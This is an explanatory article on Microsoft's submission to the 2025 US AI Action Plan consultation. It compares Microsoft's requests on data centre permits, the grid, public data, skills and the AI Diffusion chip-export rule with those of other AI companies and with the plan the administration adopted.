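# Microsoft's submission to the 2025 US AI Action Plan consultation

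## The consultation and what Microsoft filed

In March 2025 Microsoft sent the White House written advice on US artificial intelligence policy, in response to a consultation that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) had opened in February ahead of a national AI Action Plan. The government later published 10,068 responses, and it released the plan on 23 July 2025. Microsoft's filing covered electricity and data centres, public data, workforce training, national security and technical standards. The company had a commercial interest in most of these subjects. It runs data centres on a very large scale, sells cloud services to US defence and intelligence agencies, and was at the time a major partner of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT.

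### From executive order to plan

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Donald Trump revoked the Biden administration's 2023 executive order on AI, which his officials regarded as a burden on private developers. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which directed his science adviser, his "AI and Crypto Czar" and his National Security Advisor to develop a replacement policy. *The People Have Spoken* (2025), a Harvard Kennedy School working paper by Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka on the consultation responses, notes that they had 180 days to do so.

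OSTP's request for information followed on 6 February. In such a request, a US agency publicly invites written advice from anyone interested and commits itself to very little. In this one, the National Science Foundation's *Request for Information* (2025), officials promised only to consider the comments. NITRD, the coordination office for federal computing research, collected the replies for OSTP.

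OSTP asked each person or institution to submit a single response of no more than 15 pages by 15 March. It suggested about twenty topics, including chips, energy use, intellectual property and export controls. It also said the plan was meant to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance" and to avoid imposing "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" on private developers. Because OSTP had already announced these preferences, talk of American leadership in a company's filing is weak evidence of what the company would have asked for unprompted.

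Every respondent also had to state that the government could reuse the text "without attribution", which makes influence hard to trace. Officials could use a proposal from Microsoft, or from anyone else, without having to credit it, so a resemblance between a filing and the plan does not show where the idea came from. Several companies also often asked for the same thing.

NITRD published the responses on 24 April (NITRD, 2025), after its staff removed duplicates and irrelevant submissions, which left 10,068. The White House announcement described the comment period as seven weeks, which is right only if counted from the executive order. Respondents had a little over five weeks between the notice and the deadline.

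The AI Action Plan appeared 181 days after the order. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that it has 23 pages and dozens of recommendations for federal agencies. The administration arranged them under three pillars: accelerating innovation, building American AI infrastructure, and leading in international diplomacy and security. Trump also signed three accompanying executive orders, which cover permits for data centres, exports of American AI technology, and what the administration calls "woke AI" in the federal government. The law firm Arnold & Porter listed the orders in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025).

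### Who answered

Microsoft's submission was unlike most of the 10,068 responses, 9,313 of which (about 93%) came from individuals. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, used AI to extract recommendations from the responses and published a breakdown in *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025). Around 40% of these individual responses were anonymous or under an obvious pseudonym, and around 95% concerned AI and copyright, with many focusing on the effect on artists. IFP judged more than 90% of them to be extremely short, negative in tone and without substance.

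That left 721 responses that IFP thought likely to contain substantive policy ideas, and it found 4,784 recommendations in them, between six and seven per response. IFP's test was crude because it in effect equated substance with coming from an organisation. Carvão and colleagues, who sorted the same archive with a Google language model, discarded only 485 responses as unserious, off-topic or too vague and kept 9,583. The 721 is therefore better read as a count of institutional responses than as a count of responses with useful ideas.

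The most common topics among the recommendations were standards and regulation, infrastructure (1,129 recommendations), and data and intellectual property. IFP found that frontier AI developers, the companies whose models are at or near the highest level of capability, concentrated on global engagement, infrastructure and deregulation, and avoided ethics, civil rights and evidence of risks. Other respondents were more willing to discuss evidence of risks. Across the whole set, IFP counted 605 recommendations on gathering it, including standard tests for models and systems for reporting incidents.

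IFP reported this for frontier developers as a group, without naming companies, so it is unclear how well it fits Microsoft. Carvão and colleagues read 45 responses closely and grouped Microsoft with IBM among older suppliers of business technology that present trust and accountability as conditions for AI adoption. They contrasted both with OpenAI, Meta and Amazon, which put more weight on speed. But they also found that industry respondents of every kind rarely mentioned algorithmic discrimination or equity, so the part of IFP's finding about ethics and civil rights may well hold for Microsoft.

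### The filing as a document

Microsoft's filing is in NITRD's public archive, but this description relies on three second-hand accounts of it. Axios reporters saw a summary before the deadline and described it on 13 March in *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025). PYMNTS, a business news site, covered the filing in *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want* after the government released it. Carvão and colleagues included it among the 45 submissions they covered and quoted it with page numbers.

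None of these writers gives the exact filing date, the signer's name or the section headings. A summary existed by 13 March and the deadline was 15 March, so Microsoft filed at about the middle of the month. Carvão and colleagues quote from page 14, so the submission used all or nearly all of the 15 pages OSTP allowed.

Their page references also show the submission's rough order. On page 1 Microsoft told the government that it was investing more than $50 billion in American AI infrastructure in 2025. On pages 8 to 10 it argued that defence and intelligence agencies should use American AI models, and warned about threats from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. The passages on public trust and on funding for NIST, the federal agency that writes voluntary technical standards, are on pages 13 and 14. Infrastructure, data and skills, which both news outlets treated as central, presumably take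 up much of the rest.

PYMNTS sorted Microsoft's requests under four labels: computing and energy resources; access to high-quality data; trust, safety and national security; and workforce skills. A journalist probably wrote these labels rather than taking them from the filing's headings, since PYMNTS gave every company in its round-up similar short labels.

The two news accounts agree on most of the substance, including protection against AI-enabled fraud and better cybersecurity. Of the two, only Axios reported support for NIST and for the CREATE AI Act, a bill to give researchers shared computing resources, and only PYMNTS mentioned the use of AI in defence. Carvão and colleagues quote the filing on both NIST and defence, so the differences must come largely from what each outlet had room for. Microsoft may therefore have made requests that are missing from one of these accounts, or even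 from all three.

Fortune's comparison of the big AI companies needs more careful reading because it does not draw on Microsoft's filing. *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* (Meyer, 2025) compared OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft on 17 March, two days after the deadline. Microsoft had not yet published its full submission, as Meyer disclosed, so the article used a blog post by Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, on the Biden administration's chip export rule.

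Using Smith's post in place of the filing skews the comparison. Microsoft appears in only one policy section, the one on export controls. Under infrastructure, Meyer credited OpenAI, Anthropic and Google with asking for faster permits for transmission lines, although Axios had reported four days earlier that Microsoft wanted faster federal permits for data centres and energy projects. Someone who read only Fortune would think Microsoft's advice was mostly about chips. Smith's post is good evidence of what Microsoft thought about the export rule in February, when he wrote it, but not of what the company chose to put in its March filing.

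### Filings by groups that include Microsoft

OSTP wanted one response per institution, but trade associations and coalitions could also respond, so a large company could have its interests represented several times. The clearest example for Microsoft is AI Progress (2025), a coalition on AI and copyright, which filed a six-page letter on 14 March. The letter lists the coalition's members as Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Midjourney, Microsoft and OpenAI.

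AI Progress asked the government to affirm that training AI on publicly available works is fair use, the doctrine in US copyright law that permits some copying without the owner's permission. It argued that a model extracts patterns from works and does not serve as a market substitute for them. It opposed any statutory licensing scheme, under which developers would pay royalties on terms set by law, saying it would have to handle payments for billions of works, many of them anonymous or unclaimed. It also wanted a ban on government efforts to make companies hand over source code, algorithms or datasets.

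Microsoft is also a long-standing member of the Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade association for software companies. BSA (2025) filed on 12 March, and its first recommendation was that federal agencies adopt trustworthy and secure AI more efficiently. Carvão and colleagues quote its request for a single harmonised standard for AI governance in place of separate rules from every agency and all 50 states. Microsoft also founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to work on the safety of frontier models.

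Microsoft's membership in a group is a poor guide to what the company itself asked for. A group usually files comments that all its members can accept, and a company may join because of one issue and have little interest in the others. For example, Anthropic and Google, both members of AI Progress, disagreed sharply elsewhere about chip exports. Anthropic wanted tighter limits on exports to many countries, while Google objected that the existing rule already put disproportionate burdens on US cloud providers.

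The confusion could arise over copyright, for example. According to PYMNTS, Google, OpenAI and Meta all made the fair-use argument in their own names. None of the three accounts of Microsoft's filing mentions that argument. PYMNTS reported that Microsoft asked more narrowly for government and publicly funded data to be opened for AI training. Microsoft allowed AI Progress to list it as a member, which suggests that it has no serious objection to the coalition's main argument. But Microsoft may have preferred to leave a contentious point to the coalition, in which case attributing the AI Progress letter to Microsoft would hide that choice.

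Carvão and colleagues found that their software had labelled a Microsoft engineer's comment as the view of a big technology company. They moved it to another category because the engineer was giving a personal opinion.

### Microsoft's response to the plan

When the plan came out in July, Microsoft praised it in a short statement from Fred Humphries, its top lobbyist. Humphries said the plan "will accelerate infrastructure readiness so AI can be built and used here" and would help students and workers gain the skills they need, Insurance Journal reported. Infrastructure and skills were two of the filing's main subjects, but Humphries did not suggest that the administration had taken any ideas from Microsoft.

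Anthropic said publicly that many of the plan's recommendations reflected its own response to OSTP, and added that it wanted strong export controls and proper attention to catastrophic risks. The White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump’s Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025) includes this statement along with praise from Amazon, Meta, BSA and dozens of others, but nothing from Microsoft.

Microsoft declined to comment on the administration's recommendation that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, review the investigations it had begun under President Biden and make sure that they did not "unduly burden AI innovation". The FTC was then pursuing a broad antitrust investigation of Microsoft and had asked for documents on its data centres, software licensing and AI operations. The investigation also covered whether Microsoft's ties to OpenAI harmed competitors.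 John Lopatka, an antitrust professor at Penn State University, thought the recommendation was "bound to benefit Microsoft", though he added that much would depend on how the FTC read "unduly". Yael Ossowski of the Consumer Choice Center, an advocacy group, agreed that it would help but called it "not a blank check". Microsoft does not ask for this kind of relief in any of the three accounts of the filing.

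## Electricity, data centres, public data and skills

Most of Microsoft's domestic requests concerned what it needs to keep building data centres, mainly permits, electricity and equipment. It also asked for more public data for AI training and a national effort to teach AI skills. News accounts of the filing give each request only a line or two. Smith (2025) gave much fuller reasons for a similar list in *Winning the AI Race*, his written testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee on 8 May. But he wrote it after the filing, and in part of it he praised executive orders that Trump had signed in April, so not all its details can be attributed to the filing.

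The two documents also give different spending figures. In the filing, Microsoft said it was investing more than $50 billion in US AI infrastructure in 2025. Smith told the Senate that the company was spending more than $80 billion "this fiscal year", with more than half of it in the United States. The figures are compatible, since more than half of $80 billion could exceed $50 billion. However, Microsoft's fiscal year ran from July 2024 to June 2025, while the filing's figure is probably for the calendar year, so subtracting one from the other does not give the company's spending abroad. Smith's total also includes land, power and broadband connections, chips and cooling equipment, as well as construction.

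### Permits

Microsoft wanted the government to speed up federal permits for data centres and energy projects. In May, Smith complained that a project often needs approval from several agencies, whose reviews take years and are hard to predict. He proposed reliable timelines, standard procedures across agencies and a single lead agency to guide each application through the process. He also wanted agencies to use AI and other digital tools in their reviews. A lead agency would help mainly by preventing reviews from having to wait for one another. A firm timeline would let a company order equipment and book construction crews with some confidence about when it could start.

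The other three companies made similar requests but put more emphasis on long-distance transmission lines. Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, wrote in the company's filing that these lines can take ten years or more to complete. Developers need federal, state, local and tribal approvals, and the parties must agree on which customers will pay for the line through higher bills. OpenAI proposed a National Transmission Highway Act, intended to match the ambition of the 1956 law behind the interstate highways, to expand power lines, fibre connections and gas pipelines. It also proposed "AI Economic Zones" with faster permits, possibly including a national security waiver from environmental review.

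Anthropic (2025) asked for quicker approval of transmission lines, enforced deadlines for reviews, and the use of federal land for power plants and data centres built side by side. Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) called a potential lack of new energy supply "the core constraint" on AI infrastructure in the near term and asked for transmission and permitting reform, but gave little detail on procedure.

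Federal reform can only partly reduce delays, because a data centre on private land may need few federal permits, and local authorities or the utility can cause much of the delay. Anthropic wanted the federal government to work with state and local governments to address this, and the zones OpenAI proposed would also have involved them.

The administration gave the companies much of what they wanted on permits. Its plan, archived by AGORA as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), includes new exemptions under the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before approving it. The exemptions would cover data centre work that normally has no significant environmental effect. The plan would also open FAST-41, an existing process that coordinates permits for large projects on a public timetable, to all eligible data centres and their power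 projects. More agencies would join PermitAI, an Energy Department project that applies AI to environmental reviews.

FAST-41 and PermitAI are close to what Smith had described in May. The exemptions look more like OpenAI's request, and the recommendation to make federal land available looks like Anthropic's. CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI*, an analysis from a Georgetown University research centre, counts the data centre permitting order that Trump signed alongside the plan among the steps that put the plan into operation. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* described the plan's infrastructure priorities as consistent with the company's own submission. Microsoft could have said much the same, since all four companies had asked for faster permits.

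### The grid and its equipment

A finished data centre is of little use until the local grid can power it. Smith told the Senate that the country relies on 50-year-old infrastructure that cannot meet rising demand from AI, factories returning to the US and the wider switch to electricity. He called for more transmission and generation, and recommended building on the existing Federal-State Modern Grid Deployment Initiative. Microsoft also asked for a modernised grid in its filing, but none of the accounts gives a figure for how much power the company thought the country needed.

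Anthropic did give a figure, suggesting that the government consider a national target of 50 additional gigawatts for the AI industry by 2027. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Anthropic expected that training a single frontier model would by then need computing clusters drawing about five gigawatts. It multiplied this by the number of leading developers, then added the power needed to run models for customers. Its filing proposed the 50 gigawatts as a target, though PYMNTS described the figure as a projection of need.

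Anthropic's target was very high for the time. Google cited a forecast that power demand from AI data centres would rise by nearly 40 gigawatts worldwide between 2024 and 2026. Anthropic was asking for more new supply than that in the United States alone, although over a slightly different period. It also had a reason to aim high, since it warned that developers might otherwise move abroad.

Google emphasised the existing grid more than the others did. It wanted closer links between regional grids and incentives for utilities to use their current equipment more efficiently. The AI Action Plan takes a similar approach. Its grid recommendations include keeping existing power stations open, upgrading lines along existing routes, and finding ways for large users to manage their consumption when supply is tight, which would put some of the burden on data centre operators. The administration also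 wanted to connect new sources such as advanced geothermal and nuclear power quickly. None of these recommendations is on the scale of OpenAI's proposed transmission act.

Microsoft also asked for more US manufacturing of grid components and AI hardware. Even with permits, a utility cannot connect a data centre without transformers, which change the voltage of the supply, and switchgear, which controls and protects circuits. OpenAI proposed dealing with shortages of turbines, high-voltage transformers and switchgear for data centres through the Defense Production Act, which lets the government move chosen orders to the front of a manufacturer's queue. That could help AI companies quickly, but it would make other buyers wait. The new factories implied by Microsoft's proposal would increase the total supply but take longer to have an effect.

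The plan has a section on restoring American chip manufacturing, with fewer conditions on federal subsidies and fewer regulations slowing new factories. The infrastructure pillar has no equivalent section for the transformers and other grid equipment that Microsoft's utilities need, so the company got a clearer answer on chips.

### Public data and copyright

Microsoft asked the government to open its own data and other publicly funded data to AI training. Smith later called the federal government "one of the largest untapped sources" of high-quality data and said that many of its datasets were either inaccessible or unusable for AI development. Smith argued that publishing them in usable formats would let start-ups, universities and nonprofits compete on equal terms with large companies, because all of them could train on the same data. This argument is only partly convincing, because few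 organisations have the computing power to make full use of the data. The CREATE AI Act, which Microsoft also supported, would narrow that gap for researchers.

OpenAI and Google made overlapping requests. OpenAI wanted agencies to digitise records that exist only on paper or in other analogue forms, building on the National Archives' use of software that turns scanned pages into searchable text. In exchange, developers could help governments draw policy lessons from the data. Google asked the government to release datasets useful for commercial training and, separately, to adopt more machine-readable documents. Anthropic made no comparable request. Its data recommendations were about better government surveys of how people and businesses use AI.

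The administration's plan was more cautious than Microsoft's request. It proposed rules to make federal data more accessible to statistical agencies, and secure computing facilities where approved users could work with restricted data. It would also require federally funded researchers to disclose non-sensitive datasets that AI models used in their work, which is close to Microsoft's point about publicly funded data. But the plan mostly covers scientific data and controlled access, and it makes no general promise that companies can download large federal archives for commercial training.

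Government data also avoids much of the copyright dispute, because federal agencies generally hold no US copyright in what their employees write. OpenAI and Google wanted to be able to train on copyrighted works as well. OpenAI argued that its models learn patterns from works and do not replicate them for the public, so training creates something new without eroding the works' commercial value. It also argued on national security grounds that Chinese developers would use copyrighted data regardless, and that if American companies could not, "the race for AI is effectively over." OpenAI also saw government data as a partial fallback that would be particularly important if copyright rules tightened.

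Google defended fair use and text-and-data-mining exceptions, which in some countries explicitly allow automated copying for analysis. It said these rules spare developers long, unpredictable negotiations with data holders without significantly affecting rights holders. Many authors and publishers dispute the last claim. If developers would otherwise buy a licence, an exception costs the rights holder that fee, even when the model never reproduces the work.

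Nothing indicates that Microsoft took a position on fair use in its filing, and Smith did not raise copyright in May either. The detailed passage after his call for "open and broad access to public data" is about government datasets, though the phrase alone could be read as defending training on anything published online.

Microsoft's name appears on a fair-use argument through AI Progress, a coalition whose letter lists it as a member. The coalition relied on earlier cases in which courts had allowed copying for a new purpose, including Google's scanning of millions of books to make them searchable. One weakness of the comparison is that a generative model can produce text that competes with a book, whereas a search tool points readers towards it. The coalition answered, as OpenAI did, that models learn patterns.

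The AI Action Plan does not mention fair use. A commentary from Georgetown Law called this a "surprising snub" to the AI industry and suggested that lobbying by Hollywood studios might explain it. That is possible, but a simpler explanation is that courts were already considering the question and a White House plan could not settle it for them. The commentary also overstates OpenAI's request when it says the company had sought immunity from copyright lawsuits. OpenAI asked the government to monitor litigation and weigh in where it saw important principles at risk.

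When the plan came out, courts had reached different conclusions about whether training AI on copyrighted work was fair use. In February 2025 a judge ruled against Ross Intelligence, which had trained a legal research tool on a competitor's case summaries, though the tool was not generative AI. In June another judge found that Anthropic's training on legally purchased books was fair use. A third judge, Vince Chhabria, criticised the reasoning of the Anthropic decision in an opinion on a similar case. Georgetown Law saw no sign that the question was settled.

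### Skills

Microsoft wanted the government to lead a national effort to teach people about AI and prepare them for future jobs. In May, Smith argued that the countries that gained most from earlier technologies such as electricity were those that adopted them most widely, which depended on how quickly people learned to use them. He proposed AI education in schools and community colleges, along with more advanced training for professionals. He said Microsoft was on course to train 2.5 million Americans in basic AI skills in 2025. The company would benefit commercially from such programmes, as people who learn to use AI at work are potential users of its products.

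Smith also described a shortage of skilled construction workers, which he called "perhaps the single biggest challenge" for expanding data centres. Microsoft estimated that the country would need to recruit and train half a million new electricians over the next decade to meet all its electricity needs, not only those of data centres. Smith wanted to direct existing apprenticeship money to regions with large AI projects and to revive workshop classes in high schools. The news accounts of the filing do not mention electricians, so this part of the case comes from the later testimony.

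For the construction trades, OpenAI proposed letting families use 529 plans, which are tax-favoured savings accounts for education, to pay for more training for electricians and heating and cooling technicians. It also suggested requiring AI companies to give computing power to public universities. Google asked for investment in school science and for retraining. It also wanted agencies to use existing immigration powers to help companies recruit foreign AI experts. Anthropic asked mainly for better measurement of AI's effects on work, including new questions in Census Bureau surveys.

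The plan makes AI skills a priority in federal education and training funds, and creates a research hub in the Labor Department to study AI's effects on workers. For construction, it proposes to identify the occupations that AI infrastructure most needs, expand apprenticeships in them and introduce them to pupils from middle school onwards. This is very similar to what Smith had recommended. But Trump had already signed orders on AI education and skilled trades in April, so Smith may only have been endorsing a policy already under way.

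### Who pays for the electricity

By early 2026 the political argument had moved from how quickly the grid could grow to who would pay for the expansion. Utilities normally recover the cost of new lines and power stations through customers' bills. If a utility builds them mainly for a data centre and the data centre's rates do not cover the cost, households and other businesses make up the difference. None of the accounts of Microsoft's March 2025 filing includes a proposal on who should pay.

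Microsoft's *Building Community-First AI Infrastructure* (2026), announced on 13 January 2026, makes five promises to communities near its data centres. The first is to pay its way so that the centres do not raise local electricity prices. The others concern water, jobs, local taxes, and AI training and nonprofits. Plautz (2026) reported in *Microsoft vows to shield utility customers from data center costs* that the announcement came hours after Trump had urged technology companies to "pay their own way". Microsoft must have started preparing such a detailed plan earlier, but the timing shows how much political pressure there was.

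Microsoft said it would pay electricity rates that fully reflect the cost of serving its data centres, plan grid expansion early with utilities and make the centres more efficient. It would also keep lobbying for faster permits and a modernised grid, according to Asianet Newsable's *Microsoft Unveils Five-Point ‘Community-First AI’ Infrastructure Plan*. Microsoft had requested both the previous year. Smith wrote that asking the public to bear added costs would be "both unfair and politically unrealistic" when technology companies were so profitable. SpaceDaily reported that Microsoft offered its existing agreements in Wyoming and Wisconsin as models for protecting households.

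Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft Vows Its Data Centers Won’t Boost Consumer Power Costs* (2026) raised the main doubt, noting that it was unclear how the company would achieve its goals. Microsoft can offer to pay more, but state regulators generally decide what utilities may charge. The promise is also hard to check, because nobody can observe what a nearby customer's bill would have been without the data centre.

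POWER, a trade magazine, called Microsoft's move a rare voluntary commitment and contrasted it with Amazon, which a month earlier had published an analysis claiming that its data centres already covered their electricity costs. The consultancy E3, which did the analysis, estimated the surplus at about $33,500 per megawatt in 2025 for the centres it examined. Amazon commissioned the analysis, so it is not independent evidence, but if E3 was right, at least some of Microsoft's promise might cost the company little.

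Anthropic later promised to cover all the grid infrastructure costs of its data centres and any electricity price increases they caused. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic promises to pay for electricity price increases* reported that Anthropic, too, combined the promise with a call for faster permits and grid connections.

The administration wanted such promises from the whole industry. Rallies' *Administration Seeks Tech Firms to Cover 100% of AI Data Center Power*, a short item on an investment site, describes a proposed agreement under which companies would pay for all the new generation and transmission upgrades their AI data centres required. They would also sign long-term electricity contracts, which protect other customers if a data centre closes before paying for the equipment built to serve it. The companies would get federal support for faster grid connections. The Ratepayer Protection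 Pledge followed in March 2026. Like Microsoft's own promise, a pledge to the White House does not change electricity rates until utilities and state regulators write its terms into them.

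## Chip exports and the AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, an export rule that could limit how many advanced chips Microsoft put in its data centres abroad. The administration wanted to stop Chinese companies from getting American chips through third countries, and to keep the largest AI computing clusters in the United States and a small group of allies. Companies did not have to comply until 15 May, so the Trump administration had about four months to decide whether to keep, change or drop the rule.

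### How the rule worked

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, wrote the rule, titled *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It introduced a licence requirement for exports of advanced AI chips to every country, with exceptions that depended on the destination and the buyer.

Eighteen allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, made up the top tier. Companies headquartered there could generally buy chips without a licence if they certified that they would follow certain conditions on resale and use. The bottom tier consisted of Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia. BIS would normally refuse applications to export chips there. Every other country was in the middle group, which companies and journalists called Tier Two.

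The number of chips a buyer could install in a Tier Two country depended on the buyer's status. BIS set most of the limits in total processing performance (TPP), a measure of a chip's computing power. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) converted the main limits into numbers of chips. The conversion works out to about 15,800 TPP per chip, roughly the power of one Nvidia H100.

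| Buyer | Limit | Approximate number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| Any eligible buyer, without a licence | 26.9 million TPP a year | 1,700 |
| All licensed buyers in one country, combined | 790 million TPP for 2025–2027 | 50,000 |
| Approved national operator, in each country | 633 million TPP in early 2025, rising to 5,064 million in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 |
| Approved universal operator | 7% of its computing power in any one Tier Two country, 25% in all of them | Depends on the company's size |

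The licence-free allowance was meant for buyers such as universities and hospitals, and their purchases did not count against the country's allocation. A government could double that allocation by signing an agreement with Washington on export controls and technology security. BIS set the allowances for national operators about a year behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need, so these operators could build large data centres but not ones at the frontier.

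As a US company, Microsoft could apply to become a universal operator. A single approval would have let it build data centres in most of the world. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that Microsoft's chips would not have counted against the country allocations. The company would instead have faced the two percentage limits in the table and would have had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States.

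For example, an approved US company with one million identical chips must keep at least 500,000 of them in the United States. It can install up to 250,000 in Tier Two countries, but no more than 70,000 in any one of them, so it needs at least four such countries to use its full allowance.

The calculation changes if the chips differ, because the limits apply to computing power. Suppose half of the million chips are twice as powerful as the rest. The company's total then equals 1.5 million weaker chips, and 7% of that is 105,000 weaker chips or 52,500 stronger ones. The limit also rises as the company adds chips. If all its chips were identical, it would need about 1.43 million in total before it could put 100,000 in Poland.

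Approved operators also had to meet security conditions, which BIS listed in a supplement to the export regulations. Their data centres had to follow the standards that the US government applies to cloud services handling its sensitive data, and an outside assessor had to certify compliance every year. Server areas could not have windows. Each site needed either round-the-clock guard patrols or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time. Operators had to report their chips' locations twice a year and remove Chinese-made advanced chips from their supply chains.

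They also needed permission to train the most advanced closed models in a Tier Two country, but they could run finished models for customers there. BIS placed no new restrictions on customers who used American models over the internet.

### Microsoft's argument

Brad Smith set out Microsoft's position in a blog post on 27 February 2025, *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*. He wanted to keep the rule's security standards and its restrictions on how customers could use AI. He also wanted the Commerce Department to have enough resources to approve applications faster and catch illegal exports. But he asked the administration to drop the numerical caps and stop placing friendly countries in Tier Two. His examples were Switzerland, Poland, Greece, Singapore, India, Indonesia, Israel, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia.

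Smith mainly argued that the rule would make Microsoft's cloud customers less confident that they could buy more computing power later. The possibility of reaching a cap gives them a reason to look for another supplier now, even if their country is still far below it. Smith expected that supplier to be Chinese and called the rule "a gift to China's rapidly expanding AI sector". He compared the situation with the spread of Chinese 5G telecommunications equipment a decade earlier.

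In the post, Smith also appealed to the administration's interest in trade. He had just been in Warsaw to announce a $700 million expansion of Microsoft's Polish data centres, which would use electrical generators made in Indiana. He found it strange for Washington to press Europe to buy more American goods while limiting how many American chips Poland could have.

Smith did not mention that approved US operators would be exempt from the country allocations, or say how close Microsoft was to the 7% or 25% limit. The requirement to keep half of its computing power in the United States would have done little to constrain the company, since he wrote that a "solid majority" would stay there anyway.

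Keeping the security conditions would also have helped Microsoft commercially. Its work for US defence and intelligence agencies had probably given it much of the experience needed to meet them, and it could spread the cost over a very large business. A small data centre company in Malaysia would have found them much harder to meet. The conditions could still be good policy, but Smith was asking the government to remove the part of the rule that constrained Microsoft most and keep the part that constrained smaller competitors.

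It is unclear whether Microsoft repeated any of this in its filing two weeks later. Neither Axios's nor PYMNTS's account of the filing mentions a request about chip exports. OSTP had invited comments on export controls, so Microsoft could have raised the subject. But BIS was taking separate comments on the rule until 15 May, and Microsoft may have thought it better to make a detailed objection there.

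### What the other companies wanted

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also wanted to change the rule, but not in the same ways. Meyer reported that OpenAI wanted to move more countries into the top tier if they committed to what it called democratic AI principles. It also proposed a worldwide ban on Huawei's chips and on Chinese models that violate users' privacy or create security risks. OpenAI sells access to its models and needs a lot of computing power, so it would gain from having more places to build. The proposed bans would also hurt its Chinese competitors.

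Google accepted the rule's national security aims but objected that it put "disproportionate burdens on U.S. cloud service providers". As one of those providers, Google had the commercial position closest to Microsoft's. Both rent computing power to customers worldwide, some of whom need a data centre in their own country because of local data laws or because distance slows the service.

Anthropic wanted even tighter limits on the number of H100s that Tier Two countries could import. It also wanted to stop sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a less powerful chip designed to comply with earlier US controls. Anthropic sells access to its Claude models and does not rent out chips. It could have kept serving Tier Two customers over the internet, so the caps would have cost it much less than they cost Microsoft. Tighter controls would also have slowed its Chinese competitors. Anthropic has also long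 argued for export controls on security grounds, and its commercial interest does not show that this argument was insincere.

### Were the caps worth keeping?

The caps would have limited the number of chips available to divert if other safeguards failed, because a country could import only 50,000 outside approved data centres. Inspectors can miss a shell company or a false delivery address. BIS cited credible public reports that Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy controlled chips in countries without restrictions.

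The licence-free allowance weakened this protection because purchases under it did not count towards the cap. Thirty shell companies buying 1,700 chips each could have collected 51,000 in a year, more than the country's three-year allocation. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) recommended cutting the allowance to about 300 chips, then doubling it each year for three years as chips improved. The think tank wanted to keep a country cap, whereas Smith wanted to abolish the caps.

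Carnegie agreed with Microsoft on other points. It wanted to put Poland, Switzerland and Israel in the top tier and give India a larger allocation. It also thought the 7% limit would do little for national security, given the 25% limit and the security conditions. This strongly supports Microsoft's case, because the 7% limit was the one most likely to affect an approved cloud company in a single large market.

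But Smith's list of friendly countries also included some with a higher risk of diversion. The US had restricted chip exports to the UAE and Saudi Arabia since 2023, partly out of concern that the chips could reach China. Smith made the same complaint about the treatment of these countries and Poland, though the case for trusting Poland was much stronger. Repealing the Diffusion Rule would remove the limits on Poland but leave the Gulf states' earlier licence requirements in place.

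Smith's claim that buyers would turn to China was plausible as a long-term risk, but he named no customer that had done so. Carnegie described Chinese competition in cloud services as "latent but real", which is less urgent than his account. Smuggling is evidence against an immediate switch, since Chinese companies would have little reason to smuggle American chips if they could get enough good ones at home. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports an estimate by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis that restricted Nvidia chips with a total power demand of more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China. Even if this estimate is right, it does not show that the caps would have prevented the smuggling, because the government never enforced them.

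The caps also gave Washington something to offer other governments. An agreement with the United States doubled a country's allocation and was required for its companies to become national operators. Carnegie valued this bargaining power and suggested using it to press Gulf states to stop investing in China's AI and chip industries. But it doubted that the government had enough staff to negotiate with dozens of countries at once. The Biden administration had taken months to help broker a single deal between Microsoft and G42, an AI company in the UAE, and the wait for chip licences had frustrated both sides.

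Overall, the evidence supports Microsoft's objections to the 7% limit and to the treatment of countries such as Poland. The evidence for dropping every cap is much weaker, because security rules for approved data centres do not cover chips that go to other buyers.

### Withdrawal and the Gulf deals

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule. Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls, had told staff not to enforce it in the meantime. The decision went further than Microsoft had asked, because the security conditions for approved operators lapsed along with the caps.

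Trump toured the Gulf that week. The United States and the UAE announced plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, and Nvidia agreed to supply chips to Humain, an AI company owned by the Saudi state. The US government was now negotiating over chips with one country at a time. Carnegie had warned a few days earlier that overly generous Gulf deals would waste American bargaining power and move a strategic industry abroad. Microsoft benefited from the new approach, and in November 2025 it announced that it had received licences to ship more Nvidia chips to the UAE. It still needed licences, but it no longer faced the prospect of a fixed percentage limit.

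In July, the AI Action Plan made export promotion a federal programme. It told the Commerce Department to collect proposals from groups of companies for packages of American chips, models, software and applications, which the government would help to sell to friendly countries. The plan warned, much as Smith had, that countries unable to buy American technology would turn to rivals. This similarity is weak evidence of Microsoft's influence, because Vice President JD Vance had called for bringing American AI to the world in a speech at a Paris summit before Smith wrote his post, and Smith praised him for it. Besides promoting exports, the plan proposed using location-checking features on chips to detect diversion.

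### Sales to China

In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, which halted sales, as Anthropic had wanted. In July the administration said it would grant the licences.

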